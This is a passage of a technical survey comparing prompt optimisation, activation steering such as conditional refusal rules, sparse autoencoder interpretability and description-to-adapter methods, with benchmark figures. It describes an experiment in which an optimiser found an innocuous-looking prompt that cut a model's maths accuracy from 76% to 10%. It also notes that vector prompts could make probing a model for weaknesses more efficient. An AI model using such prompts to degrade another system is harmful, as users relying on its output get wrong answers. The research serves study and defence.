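Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Vector Prompt Interfaces Should Be Exposed*, argue that text is the wrong medium for this kind of optimisation. A model converts every token of a prompt into a vector before processing it. The Salesforce team wants providers to let customers supply such vectors directly, including ones that don't correspond to any word. In their experiment, Llama 3 8B sorted sentences from film reviews into five grades of sentiment. As the number of labelled examples grew, prompts optimised with TextGrad soon stopped improving, while vector prompts kept getting better. The model's attention was also spread more evenly across the 32 vectors than across the words of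 a text prompt. This is thin evidence for changing every provider's interface, since it comes from one model and one task. The experiment also compares two optimisers, not just two kinds of prompt, and text prompts might have kept improving for longer with a better optimiser, given that GEPA beat TextGrad by 6 points on GPT-4.1 mini. The researchers tuned the vectors by gradient descent, which customers of a closed model can't do, and they acknowledge that methods without gradients usually do worse.

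The paper considers two objections to vector prompts. The first is that text prompts are good enough, to which Yang and colleagues reply that long ones become brittle and hard to maintain. The second is that vectors would make it easier to probe a model for weaknesses. They reply that an attacker would still see only the model's outputs, but concede that vectors could make the search for a particular behaviour more efficient, which matters when providers rely on query limits. Vectors would also remove one of DSPy's main advantages, because nobody can read a vector to see what the optimiser put into it.

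### The metric is the specification

In DSPy, the metric specifies the program's behaviour more than the declaration does. The declaration `review -> sentiment` only names the fields, and the optimiser selects prompts that score well, even if they don't do what the user intended. Agrawal and colleagues demonstrated this by reversing the metric, so that the optimiser GEPA searched for a prompt that made GPT-5 mini fail at mathematics without leaving out or contradicting any instructions. It found one that added trivia about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins. Accuracy on AIME-2025 fell from 76% to 10%, mostly because the model ended its responses with the placeholder from the format instruction instead of a number.

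A metric can also go wrong by accident. In the PUPA task, a trusted model rewrites a user's private request before sending it to a more powerful outside model, and the score combines the quality of the answer with the amount of personal data leaked. Suppose an optimiser has found three prompts for the rewriting step, with these invented results:

| What the prompt does | Quality | Data leaked | Score: quality only | Score: average of quality and privacy |
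|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sends the request unchanged | 0.95 | 100% | **0.95** | 0.475 |
| Removes most personal details | 0.94 | 10% | 0.94 | **0.92** |
| Removes all personal details | 0.80 | 0% | 0.80 | 0.90 |

If the metric measures only quality, the optimiser returns the first prompt, which sends every name and address to the outside company. If it averages quality and privacy, the optimiser returns the second prompt, which still leaks a tenth of the data. A user who wants no leaks needs a metric that gives zero to any answer with a leak. Even then, the optimiser can check for leaks only on its examples, and a new request might contain a kind of personal detail that none of them included. If the user knows the details in advance, an LMQL query can ban those exact words from the outgoing text, but not a paraphrase that identifies the same person.

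## Rules over a model's internal concepts: conditional steering

Conditional steering applies rules such as "if the request asks for legal advice, refuse" to a model's activations, without changing its prompt or weights. While the model reads a request, software checks the activations for the rule's concept (here, legal advice). If it finds the concept, it adds a direction that produces the specified behaviour (here, refusal). Unlike LMQL's lists of allowed and banned words, such a rule can refer to a topic or a tone, but someone has to find that topic or tone inside the network first. Experiments suggest that concepts are much easier to detect in a network than to control. In a 2026 comparison of 23 methods, no steering method had a stronger effect than a good prompt without causing more side effects.

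### Finding a concept in the activations

The simplest way to find a concept is to compare examples. To find a direction for baseball, software runs the model on texts about baseball and on other texts, averages the activations at one layer for each group, and subtracts one average from the other:

$$v = \text{mean}(h^+) - \text{mean}(h^-).$$

If the averages are (4, 1) and (1, 2), the direction is their difference, (3, −1). This method, called DiffMean, needs no training and few examples. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) used 72 texts with each concept and 72 without it, which a language model wrote for less than $0.00006 each. The direction can steer the model. It also works as a probe, because its dot product with an activation vector gives a score for how strongly the concept is present.

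A sparse autoencoder finds directions without labelled examples. It is a small network that learns to compress and rebuild a model's activations. An encoder turns each activation vector *h* into a much longer list of numbers *z*, nearly all of them zero, and a decoder rebuilds *h* from the list:

$$z = \sigma(hW_{\text{enc}} + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = zW_{\text{dec}} + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

Training minimises the error in $\hat h$ plus a penalty for every number in *z* that isn't zero. Each entry of *z* is a feature, and the matching row of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is its direction, $d_f$. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, used autoencoders with about 131,000 features, of which only 10 or 11 were typically active at once. To steer with a feature, software sets it to a chosen value α, rebuilds the activations and adds back whatever the autoencoder had failed to rebuild. Most terms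 cancel, which leaves

$$h' = h + (\alpha - z_f)\,d_f.$$

If a feature is at 2 and the user sets it to 10, the software adds eight times the feature's direction. In the best-known example, mentioned on the podcast Cognitive Revolution, Anthropic set a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge to an artificially high level in a version of its model Claude.

Autoencoder features don't come with names. Usually a language model reads the texts that activate a feature and writes a label, which may be wrong or too narrow. Jørgensen and Hansen instead used the tags that people give their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. A feature that is active mainly in posts tagged "baseball" gets that label. Either way, users can only choose from the concepts that the autoencoder learned. Developers can avoid having to find and label features by building named concepts into the model from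 the start, as the company Guide Labs did with Steerling-8B.

### A rule with a threshold

Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, introduced a method they call CAST, developed largely at IBM. It needs a condition direction *c*, a behaviour direction *v*, a strength α and a threshold θ. In a slightly simplified form, it computes

$$h' = h + f\,\alpha\,v, \qquad f = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \dfrac{|c \cdot h|}{\lVert c\rVert\,\lVert h\rVert} > \theta,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

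The fraction measures how closely the activations line up with the condition, from 0 to 1. Suppose *c* = (1, 0), *v* = (0, −1), α = 2 and θ = 0.5. A request with activations (3, 4) has a similarity of 3/5 = 0.6, which exceeds the threshold, so CAST changes the activations to (3, 2). A request with activations (5, 12) has a similarity of 5/13, or about 0.38, so CAST leaves its activations unchanged and the model answers exactly as it would have without the rule. Fine-tuning can't guarantee this, because the new weights affect every request.

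To build a rule that refuses harmful requests, Lee and colleagues took these steps:

1. For the condition, they generated 4,050 harmful prompts in 45 categories and paired each with a random harmless instruction.
2. For the behaviour, they combined 100 instructions with 100 typical openings of a refusal or of a compliant answer, which gave 10,000 contrasting pairs.
3. They extracted a direction from each set, using the direction in which the centred activations vary most.
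4. A program searched for the layer and threshold that best separated harmful from harmless training prompts. The researchers chose the strength and the layers for the behaviour by hand.

Most of the experiments take less than an hour to reproduce, and the search takes up most of that time. The search also decides whether the condition holds above or below the threshold. In the model Hermes 2 Pro, "if the request is harmful" became "if the similarity at layer 7 is below 0.048". Useful thresholds lay between 0 and 0.1 in that model, but between 0.4 and 0.6 for harmfulness in another model, Zephyr. A user can write the same rule for both models, but the compiler has to find new numbers for each.

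The team tested the rule on 450 harmful and 500 harmless requests that it had not used to build it. The table gives the percentage that each model refused without steering, with the refusal direction always on, and with the rule:

| Model | Harmful: none | Harmful: always on | Harmful: rule | Harmless: none | Harmless: always on | Harmless: rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 1.8B | 45.8 | 100.0 | 90.7 | 0.0 | 96.4 | 2.2 |
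| Danube 3 | 46.2 | 77.1 | 69.8 | 0.6 | 46.0 | 1.8 |
| OLMo SFT | 53.1 | 93.3 | 86.2 | 5.2 | 89.6 | 6.0 |
| Zephyr Beta | 35.8 | 99.3 | 88.2 | 0.2 | 94.8 | 6.8 |
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3 | 98.0 | 83.3 | 1.0 | 91.8 | 2.4 |
| Qwen 1.5 32B | 80.7 | 84.4 | 86.7 | 3.0 | 80.6 | 3.2 |
| NeuralDaredevil | 25.8 | 99.1 | 83.3 | 2.4 | 98.6 | 3.0 |

With the rule, Hermes 2 Pro refused 375 of the harmful requests, up from 87, and 12 of the 500 harmless ones, up from 5. With the direction always on, it refused 459 of the harmless requests.

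The figures for harmless requests may be too favourable for two reasons. The harmful and harmless prompts came from different datasets, so the condition could partly respond to differences in style. Random everyday instructions also include few borderline cases, such as a question about which household chemicals are dangerous to mix. To address the difference in style, Lee and colleagues ran a second experiment in which they had each of 1,300 everyday prompts rewritten to involve sexual content, legal opinions, hate speech, crime or health, so that all the topics shared the same starting material. Rules for single topics still worked selectively.

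### Combining conditions

Each condition gives a 0 or a 1, so rules can combine them like a database query. "Or" takes the larger of the two values and "and" multiplies them. With invented similarities, and thresholds of 0.5 for "legal" and 0.4 for "health", two combined rules would treat four requests like this:

| Request | Legal | Health | If legal or health, refuse | If legal and health, refuse |
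|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can my landlord keep my deposit? | 0.7 | 0.2 | refuses | answers |
| Can I take ibuprofen every day? | 0.1 | 0.6 | refuses | answers |
| Can I sue my doctor over a wrong dose? | 0.6 | 0.5 | refuses | refuses |
| Which countries use the euro? | 0.1 | 0.1 | answers | answers |

Lee and colleagues demonstrated rules with "or" and "not", but none with "and". "Not" is useful for specialised assistants because a developer can write "if the request is not about health, refuse" without listing every other topic people might ask about. Rules of this kind also held for four topics that the researchers had left out when building the rules, including gambling and financial advice. They worked better when the permitted topic was very different from the others, so limiting a model to legal questions was harder than limiting it to hate speech. For most topics, the rules worked better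 than a prompt that told the model what to answer and what to refuse.

The logic is exact, but it combines threshold results that can be wrong. If each of two conditions wrongly holds for 3% of harmless requests, joining them with "or" could affect up to 6%. If each correctly detects 90% of its cases, joining them with "and" might detect as few as 80%. CAST also checks the condition only once, when the model first reads the prompt, so an answer that strays into legal advice won't trigger a rule.

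### AxBench: detecting a concept and producing it

AxBench tests steering on a wide range of concepts, not just refusal, which chatbots already have a strong tendency towards. Wu and colleagues took 500 concepts from the labels of sparse autoencoder features and tested each method on Google's models Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, at two layers in each. For every concept, the model answered ten ordinary instructions while a method pushed it to include the concept in its answers. The researchers used five instructions to choose the steering strength from 14 options, and the other five to score the method. For prompting, a language model wrote an instruction to include the concept, and the researchers placed it before the request.

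An AI judge gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for the presence of the concept (*C*), for relevance to the instruction (*I*) and for fluency (*F*). The overall score is the harmonic mean,

$$\frac{3}{1/C + 1/I + 1/F}.$$

An answer with 2, 2 and 1 points scores 1.5, and an answer with a zero in any category scores 0. A method therefore can't do well by filling every answer with baseball and ignoring the question. The benchmark also measures detection, as the probability that a text with the concept gets a higher score than a text without it. Guessing would give 0.5. These are the averages over both models and all layers:

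| Method | What it does | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Adds an instruction | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | Trains a small correction to the activations | – | 0.741 |
| Full fine-tuning | Trains all weights (2B model and 20 concepts only) | – | 0.676 |
| LoRA | Trains an adapter | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | Trains one direction for detection and steering together | 0.938 | 0.543 |
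| DiffMean | Subtracts averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | Uses the feature with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Linear probe | Trains a classifier and steers with its direction | 0.940 | 0.098 |

DiffMean and linear probes were among the best detectors, but they steered badly. A direction can separate texts about baseball from other texts without making a model write about baseball. Similarly, choosing autoencoder features by how well they detect the concept raised their detection score from 0.695 to 0.917, but their steering score fell slightly, from 0.165 to 0.157. For conditional rules, this means there is much stronger evidence that the "if" part works than that the "then" part does.

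Wu and colleagues acknowledge that poor labels partly explain the weak results for autoencoders. Jørgensen and Hansen tested this on Gemma-2-9B with labels from Stack Exchange tags. Features for several subjects steered about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, but not as well as prompting. However, they kept only the best matches between features and tags and tuned the strength for each feature. Their result shows that some features steer well, but a user looking for a particular concept may not find one that does. They also found that the AI judge gave some answers a 0 for the concept when they clearly matched it, so some of the benchmark's low scores are wrong. They describe steering with features as "controlled damage" to the model and consider it more useful for research than for products.

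### Newer methods

Several methods from 2025 and 2026 have overtaken prompting on AxBench. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, started by measuring how a prompt changes a model's activations. They found that it changes them strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others, whereas ordinary steering pushes equally hard everywhere. Their method, A-PSR, learns to imitate the prompt. At every layer, it computes

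$$h' = h + \alpha\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w \cdot h + b)\,v,$$

where training sets *w*, *b* and *v*. The ReLU works like CAST's condition, except that it applies to each token and can vary in strength. If $w \cdot h + b$ is −1 for one token and 2 for the next, the first stays unchanged and the second moves by 2α*v*.

Jin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Steering Vector*, let users describe a concept in plain words. They trained one small network, FLAS, on about 16,000 concepts. It reads the description *c* and moves the activations in three steps, recalculating the direction each time:

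$$h_{k+1} = h_k + \tfrac{T}{3}\,v_\theta\big(h_k, \tfrac{kT}{3}, c\big).$$

*T* sets the strength. Users don't need examples of a new concept, so FLAS comes closer to a declarative interface than the other steering methods, although it has no "if" part. HyperSteer, from 2025, also uses a second network to turn a description into a steering vector. These are AxBench scores for steering at layer 20, except that A-PSR and the adapters act on more than one layer:

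| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| DiffMean | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| LoRA | 0.641 | 0.602 |
| Prompting | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| HyperSteer | 0.742 | 1.091 |
| LoReFT, trained on preferred and rejected answers | 0.805 | 0.757 |
| A-PSR | 0.871 | 1.120 |
| FLAS | 1.025 | 1.185 |

On concepts absent from its training data, FLAS scored 1.015 on the smaller model and 1.113 on the larger one, compared with 0.762 and 1.091 for prompting. The 95% confidence interval for the smaller model runs from 0.968 to 1.060. If the larger model's scores vary as much, FLAS's 0.022 lead over prompting on that model could be due to chance.

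Scores from different papers aren't always comparable. In *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026), which used a different training and selection procedure, LoRA scored 0.914 on the same 500 concepts and the smaller model, far above the 0.641 in the table. In *MAxBench* (2026), prompting scored 1.38 on AxBench's measure, and five simple linear methods scored between 0.66 and 0.70. Prompting scored 1.95 out of 2 for expressing the concept, but its answers were slightly less relevant to the instruction than those of the linear methods.

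AxBench also mostly tests whether a model can mention a topic. For instructions about format, such as writing a given number of sections, prompting usually did better than steering. Gemma-2-9B followed 85.7% of these instructions with a prompt and 71.9% with the best version of A-PSR. Combining the prompt with a single-layer version of A-PSR raised the figure to 93.1%, with almost no loss of coherence.

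### Counting the side effects

Steering can make a model worse at mathematics or more biased even when its answers remain fluent and relevant. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods on eleven measures of side effects, including general knowledge, mathematics, social bias, truthfulness and refusals. On Gemma-2-9B, A-PSR raised the score for expressing the target concept by 1.30 points out of 2, but the eleven measures worsened by an average of 12% of their range. On both Gemma models, any steering method that had a stronger effect than prompting also did more damage. This result depends on weighting all eleven measures equally, and some methods beat prompting on individual measures.

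Yang and colleagues also gave the models instructions in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish, after building each method from English examples. This selection of their results is for Gemma-2-2B. The first three columns of figures are changes on scales from 0 to 2 with English instructions, and the last is the share of the overall improvement that remained in the other languages:

| Method | Concept gained | Relevance lost | Fluency lost | Effect kept |
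|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written for the concept | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 100% |
| Prompt with fixed wording | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 98% |
| LoRA | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 92% |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 92% |
| FLAS | 1.06 | 0.67 | 0.15 | 43% |
| DiffMean | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 46% |

FLAS had only a slightly stronger effect than the tailored prompt and made answers much less relevant. It may have led in Jin and colleagues' tests partly because it was compared with weaker prompts. The prompts in this study came from DeepSeek-V3.2, a more capable model than GPT-4o-mini, which wrote AxBench's prompts, and the gap between the first two rows shows how much a prompt's wording matters.

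Steering does have practical advantages. Users can adjust its strength gradually, and it takes up no space in the prompt. DiffMean and HyperSteer kept much of their effect with only a few examples per concept, while A-PSR, FLAS and LoRA needed more. The study didn't test CAST. A condition should reduce side effects by switching steering off for most requests, but when the condition holds, the model is still steered at full strength.

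### Steerling-8B: concepts in the architecture

Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) describes Steerling-8B, a language model that passes every output through a set of concepts people can understand. A developer can see which concepts were active when the model produced a harmful answer and suppress them. The developer can also record the pattern of concepts active when the model replies "I cannot help with that" and impose it on another request.

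Guide Labs tested a combination of the two on prompts about weapons, chemical agents, self-harm and manipulation. The share of prompts that led to harmful answers fell from 80% to 29%. The company says this was a larger drop than fine-tuning on 10,000 corrective examples achieved. But the fine-tuned model was a LLaMA model with 8 billion weights, not Steerling-8B, so some of the difference could come from the model rather than the method. Also, 29% is high for a safety measure, even if neither model had prior safety training.

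Guide Labs gives no figures for lost quality or for refusals of harmless requests. These figures matter because imposing the pattern of a refusal would make the model refuse almost anything, as Lee and colleagues found when they steered a model without a condition and tested it on harmless requests. A developer could presumably add a condition to Steerling-8B, since its concepts can be read, but Guide Labs reports no test of this. The company acknowledges that the method depends on the quality of the concepts and that tests of its reliability have only begun.

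Guide Labs also traces answers to similar passages among 11 billion pieces of training text. In one of its examples, it traces the statement that Barack Obama was the 44th US president to an article about Abraham Lincoln. The article has a similar subject but is very unlikely to be where the model learned about Obama. Deleting the closest match from the training data might therefore leave the model's behaviour unchanged.

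### Do networks have parts that people can name?

Sparse autoencoders became popular because individual neurons seemed impossible to interpret. One neuron in a vision model responded to both cats and cars, and neurons in language models seemed to respond to similarly unrelated things. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network has to represent far more concepts than it has neurons, so it uses the same neurons for unrelated concepts.

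Nick Cammarata helped develop this explanation but rejected it in October 2026. He works at Goodfire, a company that also uses features and probes in training, an approach it calls intentional design. In passages that the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes, Cammarata reports preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B. He estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" (presumably the positive and negative sides of each neuron's output) have one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and roughly 2–4% remain unexplained. He says results were similar for models with up to trillions of weights.

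He thought researchers had been looking for the wrong kind of name. After re-examining the images that activated the cat-and-car neuron, he concluded that it detects V shapes. Neurons also acquire new meanings that develop from old ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", in which "i" and "y" are not adjacent.

Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, wrote that the announcement might mark one of the most important days in the history of deep learning. In his newsletter Hyperdimensional, he was more careful and warned that Cammarata could be wrong about the finding or what it means. Mowshowitz calls the work solid but partly overstated. He objects in particular to describing it as a jump from 1.7% to 90% of neurons understood, since the two figures don't measure the same thing. According to one post he quotes, OpenAI staff from other fields were excited,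 while interpretability researchers, including Leo Gao, thought the work was merely fine.

Ball illustrates the new view with an imaginary neuron that responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit and insulin, all of which are made in Italy. The example also shows why the 90% needs checking, because with enough effort people can find something in common between almost any set of items. A description is convincing only if it predicts which new texts will and won't activate the neuron.

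Even if the estimate is right, there may be no neuron for the concept a user wants in a rule. Cammarata describes a neuron that tracks a sense of righteousness when a bargain works better than the expensive alternative. He expects deceptive behaviour to have many building blocks, which researchers will discover only by looking. A rule against deception would then need a long list of neurons, and someone would have to work out which ones to include.

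Other concepts may not fit a single direction either. In *Thinking in Silico*, Cognitive Revolution's interview with Goodfire's chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, a vision model's concept of a rabbit takes up several dimensions, with the ears in one place and the face in another. CAST has one direction and one threshold for each condition, so it might detect only part of such a concept. Steering experiments give mixed evidence on whether one direction is enough. When Jin and colleagues limited FLAS to a single step, its score on unseen concepts fell from 1.015 to 0.837, which suggests that moving activations in a straight line is often not enough. But A-PSR came close to FLAS on the larger model with only one direction per layer, by varying the strength from token to token.

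## Turning a written description into an adapter: Text-to-LoRA and Program-as-Weights

Text-to-LoRA and Program-as-Weights use a second network to generate a LoRA adapter from a user's description of a task, which can be just a sentence or two. The user needs no labelled examples and gets the adapter in seconds. Like the steering method FLAS, both systems rely on a network trained on thousands of descriptions, but they change a model's weights instead of its activations. The adapters clearly improve small models on tasks similar to those in the training data. There is less evidence that they help on unfamiliar tasks, and users can't easily tell from an adapter how the network interpreted their description.

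### Rules that a model learns to obey

*Fixing Model Bugs with Natural Language Patches* (Murty, Manning and colleagues, 2022) describes an early system that trains a model in advance to follow rules of the form "if *c*, then *q*", then keeps its weights fixed. If a program that classifies restaurant reviews misreads slang, a developer can write the patch "If food is described as bomb, then food is good". The patch should affect "The tacos were the bomb" but not "The authorities found a bomb in the restaurant".

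One part of the model, the gate *g*, estimates the probability that the condition holds for a text *x*. Another part, the interpreter *I*, classifies the text again in light of the consequence. If *f* is the original classifier, the result is

$$g(x,c)\,I(x,q) + \big(1 - g(x,c)\big)\,f(x).$$

Suppose the original classifier gives the taco review a 20% chance of being positive, the interpreter gives it 95%, and the gate is at 0.9. The result is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 87.5%. For the sentence about the police, the gate should be close to zero, which leaves the original answer almost unchanged.

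The researchers trained both parts on simple sentences generated from templates. Some contained invented words such as "wug", whose meaning changed from one example to the next, so the model had to use the patch to answer correctly. After that, developers could add new patches without further training.

On Yelp reviews containing slang, patches raised accuracy from 89.1% to 93.2%. Simple text replacement, such as changing "bomb" to "good", reached 91.9%. But on 67 control sentences that used the same words literally, text replacement was 88.1% accurate, while the patched model made no mistakes. Fine-tuning needed more than 100 labelled examples to match the patches on two of three datasets.

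The gate was less reliable on a second task, deciding whether a text describes two people as married. Seven patches raised the F1 score from 65.5 to 72.9, but when a patch changed an answer, its condition held in only 42.9% of cases. The system also applies just one patch at a time, so it can't combine "caviar is a kind of food" with a rule about food. Murty and colleagues expect it to do poorly on patches of kinds their templates didn't cover, such as rules that require counting.

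### A network that writes weights

A hypernetwork is a network that outputs the weights of another network. *Learning to Generate Task-Specific Adapters from Task Description* (2021) used one to turn task descriptions into adapters. Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues at the Tokyo company Sakana AI applied the idea to newer chat models in *Text-to-LoRA* (2025).

A text encoder first turns the description *z* into a vector *f*(*z*). The hypernetwork *h* receives this vector together with two learned vectors, one for the layer *l* and one for the type of matrix *m* that the adapter will change:

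$$\Delta W_{m,l} = h\big(f(z),\, E[m],\, E[l]\big).$$

The hypernetwork outputs the adapter's pair of matrices for that layer. It processes all layers as one batch, so it generates the whole adapter in a single pass. For Mistral-7B, the main model in the experiments, an adapter has 3.4 million numbers. The hypernetwork has between 5 and 55 million weights, depending on the version.

Charakorn and colleagues compared two ways of training it:

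- In reconstruction, they first train an ordinary adapter for each task. The hypernetwork then learns to reproduce the adapters' numbers from the descriptions.
- In supervised fine-tuning, the hypernetwork writes an adapter, and the frozen language model uses it on examples of the task. Gradient descent then changes the hypernetwork to reduce the language model's errors.

After about ten hours of training each, the hypernetwork trained by reconstruction averaged 61.8 on benchmarks it hadn't trained on, and the one trained by supervised fine-tuning averaged 66.3. Two adapters can do similar jobs with very different weights, which makes it hard to learn a general pattern by copying them, while supervised fine-tuning only requires that the adapter work.

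The main version trained on 479 language tasks, each with 128 descriptions written by GPT-4o mini.

### How much the description adds

These are the scores of the largest version on new tasks. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems.

| Method | Average of eight benchmarks | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, unchanged | 60.0 | 40.9 |
| Task description in the prompt | 65.8 | 40.9 |
| Three worked examples in the prompt | 66.5 | 40.9 |
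| One adapter trained on all the training tasks | 71.9 | 47.5 |
| Text-to-LoRA | 73.9 | 45.8 |
| Separate adapter trained for each benchmark | 75.8 | 53.5 |

Text-to-LoRA scored 13.9 points higher than the unchanged model. The single adapter for all tasks, which uses no description, scored 11.9 points higher, so generating a different adapter for each description added only 2 points. Most of the improvement therefore probably comes from skills that the tasks share, such as answering multiple-choice questions in the expected format.

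The averages also understate the gap between Text-to-LoRA and the separately trained adapters, because two of those adapters were poor. On PIQA, a test of physical common sense, the separate adapter scored 69.9, below the unchanged model's 72.8. On WinoGrande, a test of working out what a word refers to, it scored 51.1, compared with 64.2 for Text-to-LoRA. On the other six benchmarks, the separate adapters average 80.9 and Text-to-LoRA 74.2.

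Results on less familiar tasks were mixed. On GSM8K, Text-to-LoRA did worse than the single adapter for all tasks. The training data contained no programming tasks, yet Text-to-LoRA raised scores on two programming benchmarks, from 43.1 to 51.9 on MBPP but only from 37.2 to 39.2 on HumanEval.

### Vague and wrong descriptions

The description has to contain information about the task. In one problem from the paper, Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. The unchanged model correctly calculated 20, 80 and 160 but added them up to 240. It still answered 240 with an adapter generated from "solve this task please", but gave the right answer, 260, with adapters generated from two descriptions that mentioned mathematical reasoning.

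Charakorn and colleagues tested this more systematically on a version that had learned to reconstruct nine adapters, one for each of nine benchmarks:

| Description | Average score |
|---|---|
| Seen in training, for the right task | 73.3 |
| New, for the right task | 72.2 |
| Random string of characters | 63.5 |
| For a different task | 51.4 |

The unchanged model averages 57.8 on these benchmarks. (The paper's figure of 55.8 is an average over ten benchmarks.) Adapters generated from descriptions of the wrong task were therefore worse than no adapter, while those generated from random strings still helped, perhaps because many of the nine adapters taught the model to answer multiple-choice questions. The paper reports this test only for the version trained by reconstruction, so the version trained on 479 tasks may react differently. In both versions, the hypernetwork generates an adapter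 for any text it receives, so users get no warning when a description is too vague.

### Documents in place of descriptions

Text-to-LoRA is poor at storing the contents of a document, because it learned to prepare models for tasks. Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026), in *Doc-to-LoRA*, trained a hypernetwork *H* for this purpose. Its adapter should make the model answer a question *x* as if the document *c* were in the prompt. Training therefore minimises

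$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(y \mid x, c)\,\big\|\,p_{\theta + H(c)}(y \mid x)\big),$$

which measures how far the adapted model's answers, without the document, differ from the original model's answers with it.

On SQuAD, a test of questions about short passages, Gemma 2 2B with an adapter generated by Doc-to-LoRA reached 82.5% of the score it achieved with the passage in its prompt. Generating the adapter took less than a second. Training a separate adapter for each passage on generated questions took more than 100 seconds and gave worse results. The researchers suggest that Doc-to-LoRA may have learned to assume that every question concerns the document. If so, leaving the adapter on would also affect answers to unrelated questions.

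*Internalizer* (2026) extends the method to DeepSeek v4 Flash, a model with 284 billion weights. With an adapter for an unseen document, the model predicted 84.9% of the document's tokens correctly, about 22 percentage points more than without the adapter. But the model was given the correct preceding tokens at each step (teacher forcing), so the result doesn't show how well it would answer questions in its own words.

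### Program-as-Weights

Zhang, Hotsko and colleagues (2026), in *Program-as-Weights*, treat the adapter as a small program. They target jobs that are easy to describe but hard to code, such as finding urgent emails or repairing badly formatted data. A large language model could do these jobs, but a company would have to pay for every call. In their system, a large model prepares the program once, and a small model then runs it on the user's own computer:

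1. The user writes a description, such as "Classify if this email requires immediate attention."
2. An ordinary language model with 4 billion weights rewrites it as a clearer description with a few examples.
3. The compiler, another model with 4 billion weights, processes both versions and produces an adapter.
4. A frozen model with 0.6 billion weights, Qwen3-0.6B, loads the adapter. For each email, it receives the rewritten description and the email, and returns a label.

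The compiler builds adapters from learned parts. For each type of matrix, it has 64 building blocks $A_n$ and 64 building blocks $B_n$, and it chooses how much of each to use in each layer:

$$A = \sum_{n=1}^{64} \alpha_n A_n, \qquad B = \sum_{n=1}^{64} \beta_n B_n.$$

In a smaller training run, doubling the number of blocks raised accuracy only from 62.23% to 62.27%, so the number of blocks doesn't appear to be the main limit.

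The compiler trained for about 72 hours on three graphics processors. Its training data came from FuzzyBench, a collection of 10 million examples in more than 800 categories, all generated by GPT-5.2. The test uses descriptions that the compiler hasn't seen, and an answer counts only if it matches the reference exactly:

| Method | Exact matches on FuzzyBench |
|---|---|
| Prompting Qwen3-0.6B | 9.84% |
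| Qwen3-0.6B with one adapter for all tasks | 52.10% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, all weights fine-tuned for all tasks | 58.40% |
| Prompting Qwen3-32B | 68.70% |
| Program-as-Weights with Qwen3-0.6B | 73.78% |
| Prompting gpt-oss-20B | 85.45% |

Program-as-Weights gained much more than Text-to-LoRA from generating a separate adapter for each description. It beat full fine-tuning on the same data by 15.4 points, although some of that margin may come from using a much larger model to interpret the description.

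The small model needs about one-fiftieth of the memory of Qwen3-32B. In compressed form, it takes about 430 MB, plus 23 MB for each adapter, and generates 30 tokens per second on a MacBook M3. Compilation takes 2.33 seconds on the researchers' server and 4.12 seconds through their public demo. Of the 2.33 seconds, rewriting the description takes 1.29 seconds and generating the adapter takes 0.15 seconds.

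### Beyond FuzzyBench

The lead over Qwen3-32B disappears on other data. Zhang and colleagues collected 1,618 descriptions that users had submitted to the demo, and GPT-5.4 wrote one test case for each. Program-as-Weights matched 50.68% of the answers, and prompting Qwen3-32B matched 51.85%. The larger model also did better on all four standard classification datasets in the paper. On IMDB film reviews, for example, it scored 94.64%, compared with 90.64% for Program-as-Weights.

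Formatting probably explains part of the lead on FuzzyBench. GPT-5.2 wrote both the training and test answers, so the compiler could learn how it formats answers, while a prompted model had to infer the expected format from the description. Exact matching penalises differences in format heavily. When the researchers checked 100 of the system's answers to user-submitted descriptions by hand, they judged 65 correct, but only 48 were exact matches. Even so, the system came within about a point of a model with 50 times as many weights on real users' requests, which is a strong result.

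### One pass or a minute of training

Both systems do most of their computation while training the hypernetwork or compiler. Turning a new description into an adapter then takes one pass through that network, whereas ordinary fine-tuning starts again for every task and a prompt optimiser such as GEPA runs a new search. Users are therefore limited by what the network learned in training. If it writes a bad adapter, they can reword the description, but another pass gives the network no examples of the task to learn from.

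*Compile by Training* (Deng, Nie and Shieber, 2026) adds a short training run for such cases. Two larger models generate examples from the description, and the adapter that Program-as-Weights produced is trained on them for 100 steps. On FuzzyBench descriptions for which the fast compiler had produced no exact matches, the share of answers an AI judge marked correct rose from 22.4% to 83.6%, while compilation time rose from 3.5 to 50.9 seconds.

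The improvement on typical descriptions should be smaller, because Deng and colleagues selected cases where the fast compiler had failed. But the small model and the type of adapter stayed the same, so in most of these cases a suitable adapter existed and the fast compiler had failed to produce it. With the extra training, the adapter can also learn the larger models' mistakes.

A compiler also fits only the model it trained with. Replacing Qwen3-0.6B means retraining the compiler, whereas *Internalizer* shares most of its hypernetwork between models and refits only the first and last layers. (In weight-space programming, general-purpose language models write weights without any such training.)

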